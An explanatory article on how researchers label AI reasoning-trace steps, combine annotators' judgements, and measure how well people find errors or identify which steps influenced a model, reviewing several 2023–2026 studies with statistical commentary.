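# Combining human judgements of AI reasoning traces, and what agreement between annotators shows

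## Reasoning traces and the labels people give them

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step text that an AI language model writes before it gives its final answer. Researchers ask people to read traces and label the steps, for example as an error, a plan, or the step that settled the answer. Usually more than one person labels the same trace, and they do not always agree. Researchers then have to combine the labels into one, which they treat as the truth when training or testing a model. In the 1950s, content analysts, who sort texts into categories by hand, were already measuring how often two readers agreed. Because traces read like a person thinking aloud, there is the added difficulty that several readers may agree about what a trace means and still be wrong about the model.

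The trace below is invented, but it resembles those that models write for school arithmetic. In the problem, a bakery packs rolls in bags of 6. It fills 14 bags in the morning and 9 in the afternoon, then sells 100 rolls. How many rolls are left?

1. I will work out how many rolls the bakery packed and then subtract the ones it sold.
2. In the morning it packed 14 × 6 = 84 rolls.
3. In the afternoon it packed 9 × 6 = 56 rolls.
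4. Wait, 9 × 6 is 54, not 56.
5. That makes 84 + 54 = 138 rolls in all.
6. After selling 100, the bakery has 138 − 100 = 38 rolls left.

The final answer, 38, is correct. Each numbered line is a step, the unit that annotators label. Here a step is a sentence, as in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) and *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). Bogdan's team argue that tokens (the word fragments a model writes one at a time) are less coherent than sentences, and that paragraphs are more likely to combine several steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) divides traces more finely, splitting a sentence when its parts serve different purposes, for instance when a model states a result and then decides to double-check it.

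Six steps is not unusually short, since the school-arithmetic traces in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) averaged about four. Harder problems produce much longer traces. Bogdan and colleagues used mathematics traces that averaged 144 sentences, and Lee and colleagues counted about 456 steps per trace for one model on competition problems.

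### Is the step correct?

A model may make its first false claim in step 3 of a reasoning trace, correct it one line later, and still reach the right final answer. Whether an annotator should mark step 3 as an error depends on the labelling rule. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions. They look for the earliest step that commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the trace's own earlier reasoning. By that rule, step 3 is the first error even though the model corrects it. They don't count trying an approach and then dropping it as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way. They also don't count a plausible claim as false merely because the model left out the proof.

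A rule written for another purpose gives different labels. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), annotators label the steps of agents, which are models that act through tools such as search engines. A step gets +1 if it is correct and moves the task forward, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is incorrect or harmful. Under this rule, step 3 of the bakery example gets −1 and step 4 gets +1, because catching an earlier mistake counts as progress. Two competent annotators might well disagree on step 1, which could get +1 as a useful decision or 0 as a partial plan with nothing new in it. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) uses a narrower test, which is whether the source documents support every claim in a step, directly or by valid deduction. A step can fail that test by stating a true fact that appears nowhere in the documents.

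A trace can reach the right answer despite faulty reasoning. In the physics set, 24 of the 107 traces with a reasoning error (22%) did so. Pham and colleagues found a much higher share, 49.5%, among their traces with at least one unsupported step. But they had picked their test traces from those on which LLM judges (models that do the labelling) disagreed, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary traces. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) includes an agent run that arrives at the correct name, the actor Bill McCutcheon, after eight wasted search cycles. In the run's last check, one agent reasoned that he was a software engineer but then answered that he was an actor.

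To score annotators on correctness, researchers need a reference label, an answer that does not come from the annotators' own votes. A solved problem can supply one. Anybody can check step 3 against a multiplication table, and a physicist can check a derivation against a known result. But answer keys can contain mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems, and found the official answer incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them.

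Researchers can also plant the error themselves. Lim and colleagues took traces with correct answers, inserted a single error into some of them and verified each one by hand, so they knew exactly where the error was. However, an inserted error may not resemble the mistakes models make, so Yeadon and colleagues used natural errors instead. They located each first error by combining physicists' annotations with a debate between two LLMs, and the lead author then ruled on disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. The resulting labels are careful, but they are still judgements and depend on human reading in a way that the location of a planted error does not.

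### What role does the step play?

An annotator may instead have to say what a step is for. In the bakery trace, step 1 is a plan, step 2 a calculation and step 4 a check, or so it seems until one opens a codebook, the written definitions and examples that annotators follow. Bogdan and colleagues sort sentences into eight roles:

- problem setup
- plan generation
- fact retrieval
- active computation
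- uncertainty management
- result consolidation
- self checking
- final answer emission

Lee and colleagues also have eight roles for the text a model writes, but different ones: planning, fact, reasoning, restatement, assumption, example, reflection and conclusion. They record checking as a link between steps instead of a role. A "verify" link runs from a claim to the plan for checking it, and an "attack" link runs from a claim to the step that corrects it. So the correct label for step 4 is self checking (or perhaps uncertainty management, which covers backtracking) in the other codebook, and reasoning with an attack link from step 3 in theirs.

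Unlike a multiplication, a sentence's role can't be checked against an independent answer. The best available reference label is the reading of whoever wrote the codebook or knows it best. Such expert labels are often called "gold labels", as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) note in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, and researchers commonly treat them as the truth for the items they cover. An annotator's accuracy on roles therefore means agreement with an expert. Even with a single codebook, some cases are borderline. Two of Lee's annotators read a sentence in which the model wrote that it could use the midpoint formula to find some coordinates. One labelled it reasoning and the other planning, and both labels are plausible.

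### Did the step influence what the model wrote next?

The text doesn't show whether step 5 depends on step 4. Readers will naturally assume it does because step 5 contains the number 54, and they may be right, but the model could also have multiplied 9 by 6 again, since the problem is still in its context. This is a question about causal influence, the effect of one step on what the model writes or answers later, so its reference label has to come from an experiment on the model.

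To test whether one step influenced a later step, Levy and colleagues delete the earlier step, keep all the others, and have the model write the later step again. If its meaning changes, the deleted step influenced it. To test step 3 this way, one would leave steps 1, 2 and 4 in place and see whether the model still arrives at 138. Bogdan and colleagues mostly measure the effect on the final answer. They run the model 100 times with a sentence in place and 100 times from the point just before it, keep the reruns in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare the answers.

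Whether a step is labelled influential depends on the experiment. When Bogdan's team interrupted the model and forced it to answer at once, calculations shifted the answer most, but when the team used full reruns, plans and changes of course mattered more. Annotators therefore need a definition of "influence" before they label it, just as they need one for "correct".

Some labels that are nominally about correctness also involve judgements of influence. Fan and colleagues adopted a rule that once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on the error or is causally related to it gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves to an independent subtask. Annotators applying this rule have to judge which later steps are connected to the error. Yeadon and colleagues instead record the first false step. They do not ask which step was most responsible for the final answer, because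 they consider that judgement less reliable.

### What the labels are for

Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI began large-scale human labelling of steps with *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They compared feedback on the final answer alone with feedback on every step, and found that step-by-step feedback worked better for hard mathematics problems. They released about 800,000 step labels on some 75,000 solutions as a dataset named PRM800K. Its main purpose was to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace. These scores can help pick the best of several solutions or guide further training.

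The dataset that Fan and colleagues published in 2026 has 8,509 human step labels on 1,000 agent runs, which makes it about a hundredth of the size of PRM800K. Its annotators have at least a bachelor's degree in computer science and at least a year of experience working with LLMs, and they had to pass a test before they started. The labels are mainly used to evaluate models. Fan's team gave 20 LLMs the same runs and measured how often each model's labels matched the human ones. The models lean towards positive labels and have trouble telling a neutral step from a wrong one. In this kind of evaluation the human label counts as correct, so a model loses a point if it correctly labels a step that the annotators got wrong.

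LLMs now do much of the bulk labelling, so people also use human labels to check the LLM judge. Pham and colleagues took the labels for their 29,612 training steps from a consensus of LLM judges and used human annotators for the 2,044 test steps. For *PRO-Step* (2026), a paper on models that search for documents as they reason, the research team labelled 50 trajectories (records of an agent's successive steps) by hand and agreed with the LLM's step labels 84% of the time.

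Checking an LLM judge against human annotators can change a result. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), two annotators labelled 500 items to test an LLM judge. In a random sample of 25 items from one set of hard reasoning problems, the human consensus placed 6 in a category where the original labels had placed 11. The ranking of the datasets stayed the same, but the effect was smaller. In an earlier pilot, the judge had agreed with a human on 91% of items from the same set of problems, but that figure came from 23 easy items and did not hold on the larger sample.

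### Agreement, accuracy, reliability and validity

Annotators label items, such as single steps or whole traces. Agreement is the share of items to which they give the same label. Artstein and Poesio's *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* calculates it for two annotators by scoring each item 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, then taking the average. Accuracy is the share of labels from an annotator or a panel that match the reference label. Reliability is how far repeating the labelling would give the same labels. Validity is how far the labels measure what the researchers want them to measure.

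Suppose two clocks are both ten minutes slow. They match whenever someone checks them, today or tomorrow, so their agreement is perfect and their reliability is excellent, but their accuracy against a correct radio time signal is zero. If the signal is also ten minutes slow, the clocks match it and their accuracy is perfect, but they still show the wrong time, so the measurement lacks validity. The wrong reference answers in Humanity's Last Exam created the same problem, because an answer could match the reference and still be wrong.

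Two annotators who both skip the multiplication in step 3 will both mark the step correct, even if it is wrong. Artstein and Poesio make the same point about witnesses, who may share a prejudice and all be wrong. Harvey and colleagues add that annotators can also misunderstand the concept or misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because it means that either somebody is wrong or the scheme does not fit the material. Two panels can also differ from each other even when each is consistent. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), two human panels rating summaries each gave reliable average ratings, but the same LLM judge looked strongly validated against one panel and uncorrelated with the other.

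### From one judgement to a final label

Someone has to divide a trace into steps before annotators can judge them. For *ReasoningFlow*, one author divided all the traces so that every annotator labelled the same units. *AudioProcessBench* (2026) discarded traces with badly divided steps before human labelling started. Annotators then learn the codebook, often through a pilot round. Yeadon and colleagues began their pilot with four questions per trace and dropped two, because nearly everybody gave the same answer to one and the answers to the other fell into just a couple of its categories.

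Next, each annotator labels alone, though sometimes with help. Fan and colleagues' annotators had official solutions and labels from three LLMs, and were instructed to verify every step themselves. Such help makes a hard task manageable, but it can also lead two annotators to make the same mistake.

If both annotators mark step 3 as an error, the label is final. If they disagree, projects resolve it differently. Fan's annotators discussed the label until they agreed. Pham and colleagues brought in a fifth person, who decided after discussion with the two who disagreed. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators label every trajectory from the outset, and a label is kept if at least two of them agree on it. The *AudioProcessBench* team called in a third annotator only after a disagreement, and discarded the trace if all three gave different labels.

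According to Harvey and colleagues, labels decided by vote are often called "silver", in contrast to an expert's "gold" labels. The terms are not fixed, though. Pham and colleagues use "gold" only for steps on which three LLM judges all agreed, with no person involved.

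## How accurately people find errors in reasoning traces

Someone checking a reasoning trace can make three kinds of mistake. They can overlook an error (a miss), object to a trace that has no errors (a false alarm), or notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong step (a failure of localisation). Suppose the model in the bakery example had never corrected 9 × 6 = 56 and had ended with 40 rolls. An annotator who approved that trace would have missed the error, and one who objected to subtracting the 100 rolls would have failed to localise it. If the trace had no errors, an annotator who objected to 14 × 6 = 84 would have raised a false alarm.

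An annotator can have high overall accuracy and still miss every error. If 90% of steps are correct, an annotator who approves every step without reading is 90% accurate.

### Short traces with a planted error

Lim and colleagues tested their planted errors on 50 people recruited in university classes. GPT-5 had solved school arithmetic problems, logic puzzles and factual questions in six formats. Each participant checked the solution to one problem in all six formats, some with a planted error and some without. For each version, they could pick a step, answer "no error", or say they could not tell.

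Across all formats, participants passed 10 of 173 flawed traces as free of errors (a 6% miss rate). But they identified the step with the planted error in only 109 of the 173 (63%), although the traces averaged about four steps. They also doubted 32 of 227 correct traces (14%), counting "cannot determine" as a doubt, as the paper does. The low miss rate probably overstates their skill at spotting errors, because they saw the same problem solved six times and could suspect a trace just because its answer differed from the others. An annotator who sees a single trace can't make that comparison.

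The results by format are below. The localisation column leaves out people who missed the error or could not decide.

| Format | False alarms on correct traces | Right step, among those who picked a step | Votes for most helpful format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first, little reasoning | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 11 |
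| Several attempts and a vote among them | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 0 |
| A plan, then the solution | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 13 |
| Sub-questions solved in order | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 11 |
| A template taken from earlier problems | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 7 |

Plain step-by-step reasoning did best on both measures, but the groups are small. It drew two false alarms, against five (20.8%) for sub-questions, and if the two formats were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about one time in four. The localisation gap between plain reasoning and the plan format is much less likely to be chance, which would produce one like it less than one time in a hundred. The template format is harder to compare because the team planted errors in the factual questions only for that format and the sub-question format. If everyone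 who saw a flawed trace is counted, including those who missed the error or could not decide, localisation falls from 95.5% to 87.5% for plain reasoning and from 52.2% to 44.4% for the template.

Lim and colleagues stress that people did not prefer the formats they performed best with. The plan format is the clearest case. It got the most votes as the most helpful overall, but people who used it often blamed the wrong step. It won by only two votes, so the preference is weak evidence. The case of the sub-question format is less clear-cut than the paper suggests. Participants voted it the easiest for finding where the reasoning went wrong, and they did find the right step 90.5% of the time. It did poorly on false alarms, but that comparison rests on a handful of responses.

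On another problem, participants agreed much less when they chose the step that was most important for the answer and the step that introduced an important supporting fact, rule or check. Krippendorff's alpha is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Across the formats, it ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the key step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step. Plain step-by-step reasoning, the best format for finding errors, had an alpha of only 0.07 for supporting steps. So people may be good at spotting a false calculation and still disagree about how the steps in a trace relate to each other. The wording of the key-step question probably added to the disagreement. It asked for the step that "most directly leads to" the answer or is most important to generating it, and in the bakery trace the first could be the final subtraction and the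 second the correction in step 4. Neither question has a reference label, so the low alphas don't show who was right.

People also missed more errors when the errors were more varied. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 people each check ten solutions to school arithmetic problems, four to seven steps long. The planted errors were of nine types, including wrong operators, missing steps, invented facts and mistakes in converting units. People who read the reasoning as plain text detected 73.5% of the errors. Those who used interactive displays, which showed the same reasoning as coloured text, code or a flow diagram, detected between 80.6% and 85.6%. People using the diagram detected the most errors and took 57.9 seconds per question, compared with 64.7 for plain text.

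This result is compatible with the poor results for the plan and template formats because the two teams changed different things. Zhou and colleagues kept the reasoning the same and improved its display, with colour-coded quantities and buttons for moving between steps. Lim and colleagues prompted the model differently for each format, which changed the text itself, and a plan or a template gives the reader more to check. A project that wants better labels could reasonably start by improving the annotation screen.

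### Hard problems that readers cannot solve

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) wanted participants who could follow an explanation but mostly could not check the answer, so they recruited high-school graduates online. They gave each participant eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The model DeepSeek R1 had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement.

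Five groups of 25 people judged the final answer and did not have to locate an error. One group saw only the answer, and each of the others also saw either the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

With the answer alone, participants judged 53.8% of answers correctly, which is little better than tossing a coin, and accepted 60.9% of the right ones. With the full trace, accuracy rose to 60.4% and they accepted 76.0% of the right ones. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy is simply the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. That makes it possible to work out the latter:

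- answer alone: 2 × 53.8 − 60.9 = 46.7% of wrong answers rejected
- full trace: 2 × 60.4 − 76.0 = 44.8% of wrong answers rejected

Another table in the paper, with slightly different counts, gives 45.8% and 46.0%. Either way, the trace made people about 15 points more likely to accept a right answer but hardly changed how often they caught a wrong one.

In Palod and colleagues' study, showing people the reasoning trace raised their acceptance of wrong answers by two points at most. The paper concludes that traces are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept answers regardless of whether the answers are correct. But if that were their only effect, acceptance of wrong answers should have risen about as much as acceptance of right ones. The reported figures also show that false trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, fell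 from 47.3% with the answer alone to 41.9% with the trace, although the introduction states that traces increased it.

But the sample is too small to establish the opposite claim. Each group made about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. For a difference between two groups in the share of wrong answers rejected, the 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way, so traces could have made people noticeably better or worse at catching wrong answers without this study detecting it. The 15-point rise in accepting right answers only just exceeds its margin of about 13 points. Both margins are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every judgement were independent, but each person made eight judgements and four of the problems were the same for everybody. The paper reports no significance tests with these results.

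A different part of the data supports their worry better. After each judgement, participants said whether the trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They had accepted 86.7% of answers when they said yes and only 35.6% when they said no. Together with the reported accuracy, these figures imply that participants rejected about 16% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 78% when they did not. So people seem to be less vigilant when a trace feels clear. But they rated the trace after deciding whether the answer was right, and having just accepted an answer may well have led them to rate the trace more favourably.

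Participants who saw arguments for and against the answer accepted 67.7% of the right answers and rejected 53.1% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy was 60.4%, the same as with the full trace. The paper describes this as the only condition that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers, which is hard to reconcile with the identical accuracy. The arguments may instead have led people to accept fewer wrong answers and reject more right ones than with the full trace. That would be useful where a missed error does serious harm, but the improvement of about seven points over showing the answer alone is well within the margin of error, so the method deserves a larger trial.

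Other experiments have found a similar asymmetry. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which AI explanations made people more likely to agree with a model whether or not it was right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a system passed 122 questions to people because confidence in the AI's answer was low. Showing people the model's two candidate answers helped them on the 46 questions that the model had right but gave no significant benefit on the 76 that it had wrong. The asymmetry did not appear when people instead answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. Some annotation projects show people a model's labels before they decide, which risks the same asymmetry.

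### Expert readers

Experts do much better, at least on problems within their reach. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024), 14 faculty members and graduate students labelled 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, spending about six minutes on each. The errors occurred naturally in written maths problems, fact-checks and answers to factual questions. The team then tested experts on 35 responses from each of six sets. The experts' main weakness was missing errors. They found between 81.8% and 100% of them, and when they reported an error, they were right 95% to 100% of the time.

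Those numbers come from favourable conditions. The team designed the tasks so that people could judge them objectively, and removed the 3.8% of cases that involved subjectivity or other kinds of errors. One annotator made the labels used to score the experts, and another checked them. The experts detected errors far better than the models of early 2024, but that gap soon closed.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 AI-written proofs of mathematics competition problems. Thirteen judges marked whole proofs as correct or incorrect. All of them had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. Two judges independently marked about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them.

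From the 90.4% agreement, the team estimates that a judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If each judge errs with probability *p*, independently of the other, then both are right with probability (1 − *p*)² and both are wrong with probability *p*². They agree in either case, so 0.904 = (1 − *p*)² + *p*², which gives *p* ≈ 0.05. However, the judges' errors may not be independent. The judges disagreed on 9.6% of proofs, and one of them must be wrong each time, so these disagreements alone imply an average error rate of 4.8% per judge. Proofs on which both were wrong would add to that rate. If both overlooked the same subtle gap in another 5% of proofs, the true error rate would be nearly 10%, and they would still have agreed 90.4% of the time. This is plausible because the coordinator found that most disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and presumably two experts can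 overlook the same error.

The paper also uses the same 90.4% as the human baseline for LLM judges. GPT-5 matched the human labels on 89.3% of test proofs, and on 90.8% when the team took a majority vote over five runs. The comparison is fair as a measure of agreement, since GPT-5 matched a human judge about as often as a second human did. But Dekoninck and colleagues call it accuracy, although the human figure measures agreement between judges. They estimate that a human judge is right about 95% of the time.

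Agreement between experts drops with harder mathematics and a finer grading scale. For *IMProofBench*, Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues (2025) collected research-level problems from mathematicians, who then graded models' proofs for the problems they had contributed from 0 to 3. To test how reliable the grades were, several people graded answers to 18 of the questions, which gave 144 comparisons between pairs of grades. The two grades were identical in 56.2% of these comparisons and within one point in 89.6%. The kappa coefficient, which like alpha corrects for chance, was 0.40. Part of the drop arises because two people choosing among four grades have more ways to differ than two people answering a yes-or-no question.

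Other projects focus on choosing and pairing the graders. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), 48 evaluators with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours grading university-level proofs, each in the field where they publish. Two experts graded each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), five experts graded proofs from 0 to 7. More than 40% of the proofs had two independent grades, which were flagged as a disagreement only if they differed by more than one point. These sensible precautions make grades more consistent, but they don't measure how often the experts are right.

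### What makes an error hard to find

*Length.* The planted-error experiments used traces of about four to seven steps, whereas the mathematics traces of Bogdan and colleagues averaged 144 sentences. The good results may not carry over to traces that long. If an annotator wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a correct trace is about 4% for four steps and 76% for 144 steps.

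People who read long traces also report losing track of the reasoning. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) surveyed nine experienced users, who had to find errors in a sample trace. Several complained of overload and repetition, and four said they could not connect conclusions to their premises, particularly where the model had corrected itself or changed direction. The survey is small and has no accuracy figures, but it gives a reason to expect localisation to suffer most. A mistaken assumption may look harmless where it first appears and cause an obvious contradiction only forty steps later. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), a paper about automatic checkers, describes this gap between where an error shows and where it began, and there is no reason to think human readers are immune to it.

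*Ability to check the answer.* In the exam-problem study, participants who said they immediately knew the answer wrote it down before they saw the model's. They judged the model's answer correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only the answer, and 63.6% when they also saw the full trace. Participants who said they could not solve the problem were correct 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 58.9% with the trace. So a trace seems to help people who cannot solve the problem and may distract those who already know the answer. However, the people who knew the answer were a minority, and they were not randomly assigned to know it. A safer lesson is that solving the problem first is a good habit for annotators who can. The users Chen and colleagues surveyed did something similar when they looked claims up in a browser or compared them with what they already knew.

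*Expertise.* A lack of specialist knowledge can cause false alarms as well as misses. When Schmitt and colleagues examined disagreements between their graders, they found that the second grader had sometimes marked a proof as incorrect because it cited a result the grader did not know, even though the result existed and applied. The usual grader, who had written the question, would be less likely to make this mistake, so general mathematical ability does not replace knowledge of the particular area. One way to limit these errors is to let judges abstain, as Dekoninck and colleagues did when judges lacked the expertise or found a proof too convoluted.

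*Type of error.* The experts whom Kamoi and colleagues tested found 95.5% of GPT-4's errors when they compared its fact-checks with the evidence provided, but 81.8% when they checked maths problems that it had written to a list of requirements. Each set contained only about 22 errors, so the difference is three errors. The pattern is clearer among the research-level mathematicians, where pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the end result was correct, but only 70.4% on whether there was a calculation error and 66.7% on whether the logic was flawed.

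Identifying the type of an error is even harder than finding it. In the study by Lim and colleagues, participants picked the step with the planted error in 109 responses, but only 43 of those also identified the type of error correctly. With the plan format, none of the 12 responses that picked the right step did so. Some of the options were easy to confuse, since an arithmetic slip can look like a wrong formula. Even so, projects that ask annotators to classify errors should expect those labels to be less accurate than labels for whether an error is present.

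## Whether people can tell which steps influenced the model

An annotator can check a multiplication without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. It is harder to judge which steps influenced the model, because two models could write the same bakery trace and depend on its steps in different ways. Somebody has to change the trace and run the model again to find out what it depended on.

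In the deletion test of Levy and colleagues, an earlier step influenced a later one, the target, if the model writes the target differently without it. In symbols, let *q* be the problem, *T* all the steps before the target *t*, and M the next step that the model writes. For an earlier step *c*:

*c* → *t* if and only if M(*q*, *T* without *c*) ≉ M(*q*, *T*)

The sign ≉ means "differs in meaning from". At least one step must come between *c* and *t*, because if the last step of a model's text is removed, the model will just write that step again.

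This definition covers only direct influence. In the bakery trace, step 2 calculates 14 × 6 = 84, step 5 adds 84 and 54 to get 138, and step 6 subtracts 100. If step 2 is removed, the model can still write step 6, because step 5 contains the total. By this definition, step 2 probably did not influence step 6, although the 138 came partly from the 84. A reader who understands the arithmetic and answers that step 2 influenced step 6 would therefore get the question wrong.

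### The experiment with 80 readers

Levy and colleagues used 30 traces, in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B each correctly solved the same 15 school arithmetic problems. The models always wrote the most probable next token, so random sampling could not explain a changed step. An LLM judge rated how similar each rewritten step was to the original on a ten-point scale. The team counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and 8 or more as no change, and left out the rest. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the judge's ratings.

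From these results they built 50 multiple-choice questions. Each one showed the problem, the trace up to the target step, and four marked earlier steps. Participants had to pick the only one of the four that had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would begin if that step were missing. The 80 participants all had English as their first language and at least a bachelor's degree, and the higher-scoring half earned a bonus.

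Participants picked the right step 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The paper also gives the average as 29.3%. People with a background in science or engineering scored 28% and the others 30%. A master's degree made no significant difference, and neither did frequent use of AI or familiarity with reasoning traces. They typically spent 44 seconds on a question, and slower answers were no more likely to be right.

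Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. If every participant had a 29% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would spread the scores of 80 people from about 13% to about 45%. The actual range is only slightly wider, so there is little sign that some participants were better at the task than others. The fact that nobody reached 50%, which the paper treats as a sign of universal failure, adds little evidence beyond the low average.

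Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than guessing. The difference is statistically significant, but the main test allowed only for differences between participants, not between questions. With about 25 questions per model, a few unusually misleading questions could explain much of the gap, so it is too early to conclude that DeepSeek-R1 writes more readable traces.

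### When the readers agreed

On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step. If 80 people were guessing, this would happen on fewer than one question in 100,000, so the participants clearly shared a way of reading the traces. But the step they agreed on was correct on only 10 of the 25 questions (40%). The abstract gives 42%, which can't be correct for these questions because no whole number out of 25 equals 42%.

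The most popular answer was right on 20 of the 50 questions (40%), split evenly between the 25 with more agreement and the 25 with less. In this experiment, the popular answer was no more likely to be right when agreement was stronger.

The most popular answer was right more often than the average individual, and it may have beaten guessing. If it were unrelated to the truth, it would be right a quarter of the time, and the chance of 10 or more right answers out of 25 would be about 0.07, and of 20 or more out of 50 about 0.01. This is fair evidence that the popular answers contained some information about the model, though the 25 high-agreement questions alone are too few to establish it. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 25 runs from 21%, where agreement would be worthless as a guide to influence, to 61%, where it would be quite useful.

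### Two of the questions

Most participants correctly identified the step that influenced DeepSeek-R1 in a problem about a dance class of 20 students. A fifth of the students take contemporary dance, a quarter of the rest take jazz, and the others take hip-hop. After working out that 16 students remained after contemporary dance, the model said it would calculate 25% of 16, noted that 25% is a quarter, and then divided 16 by 4, which was the target step. Participants could choose the size of the class, the calculation of the 4 contemporary dancers, the subtraction that left 16, or the statement that the model would calculate 25% of 16. Most chose that statement. Without it, the model began to calculate 25% of 16 using the decimal 0.25 instead.

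It is debatable whether this changes the meaning, since both versions calculate a quarter of 16. The hint also made the question easy, because it contained the words "25% of 16", which appeared in only one of the four options. Two other questions that participants agreed on and got right, about a jewellery purchase and a door-to-door saleswoman, have the same weakness. In both, the model started to write much the same thing again after the deletion. Anyone who matched the hint against the options could find the answer without thinking about how the model worked.

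Participants agreed on a wrong answer in a question about a man buying 16 glasses. A glass costs $5, but every second one costs 60% of that. DeepSeek-R1 had reached the correct total of $64, and the target step was "Wait, is that right?" The most common choice was the step that calculated the discounted price of $3, presumably because people might doubt a calculation. The right answer was the first line of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without that line, the model stated the total and did not question it.

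No reader could have worked this out from the meaning of the words. The model may have been almost equally likely to double-check or to state the total after reaching $64, since both are natural next steps. A deterministic model writes whichever is more probable, so almost any change to the earlier text could then have changed what it wrote. If so, "Okay, let's see" had only a tiny effect, which the multiple-choice format treated the same as a large one. Running the model many times with and without the line would show whether the effect was tiny or large.

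### Did people misunderstand the traces?

The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting the effects of deleting a sentence. The paper's title, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, makes a broader claim, and there are several reasons to be careful about it.

Levy and colleagues sensibly chose problems that were very easy for the models, so that participants could concentrate on the links between steps. But when a problem is easy, each step contributes little to the solution. The problem statement already gives the facts, and the traces repeat them. In a question about sheep in three cities, participants favoured the step stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, but the correct choice was the step stating that Seattle has 20. Both facts also appear in other steps and in the problem itself, so the logic of the solution gives no reason to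 prefer either step.

The evidence is mixed on whether steps matter more in harder problems. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tests this by corrupting a step, cutting off the rest of the trace and making the model continue from there. Written steps had little effect on the answer in tasks that were easy for the model, and more in tasks that were hard for it.

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) reports a different pattern for questions that chain together two to six facts. The researchers overwrote the model's internal representation of a stated step and recorded whether the final answer changed to the one the altered fact implied. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed this way in about 78% of 851 trials, compared with 9% to 13% when they altered random positions. The rate stayed between 75% and 79% however many facts the question involved. In a smaller model, the stated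 steps had less effect on the answer when the chain was longer.

These results affect how we should read the human experiment because they concern facts that the model needs. When Qwen3-4B stated an intermediate fact, it usually later used it as a reader would expect. People may therefore be right about how a model uses the facts in its trace and still fail to predict when it will write "wait" or change how it sets out a calculation. Levy and colleagues did not separate these kinds of target step, so their data as reported cannot show whether this is the case.

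Deleting a sentence also doesn't always remove its idea. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that reasoning models often regenerate an important idea after it is removed, and proposes measuring a sentence's effect when its content is absent from the whole trace. The deleted idea returned in one of the human test questions, where Qwen3-32B was working out how long a 200 GB download takes if the computer restarts partway through. The influential step was the model's proposal to break the problem into parts. Without it, the model replaced the target step with a proposal to break the problem down step by step. The deleted sentence came back a few lines later, and the test counted this as influence because it had displaced the target, although the order of the steps had changed more than the reasoning.

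Finally, nobody knows what a good score would be. Half of the questions might be unanswerable from the text, like the one about the glasses, and then even an ideal reader would average only about 62% (all of one half and a quarter of the other). A score for people who had studied many deletions and learned what tends to change would help show how much of the low score comes from bad reading and how much from missing information.

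Levy and colleagues answer some of this. They argue that their test was generous, because participants had a hint and picking one influential step out of four is easier than listing every dependency in a trace. They expect the same result in other domains. They also argue that readers must identify dependencies to understand the model's process, because a reader who is wrong about what each step relied on will also be wrong about the model's strategy. They would presumably accept that no reader could have guessed "Okay, let's see", since they conclude that models use language by different rules from people.

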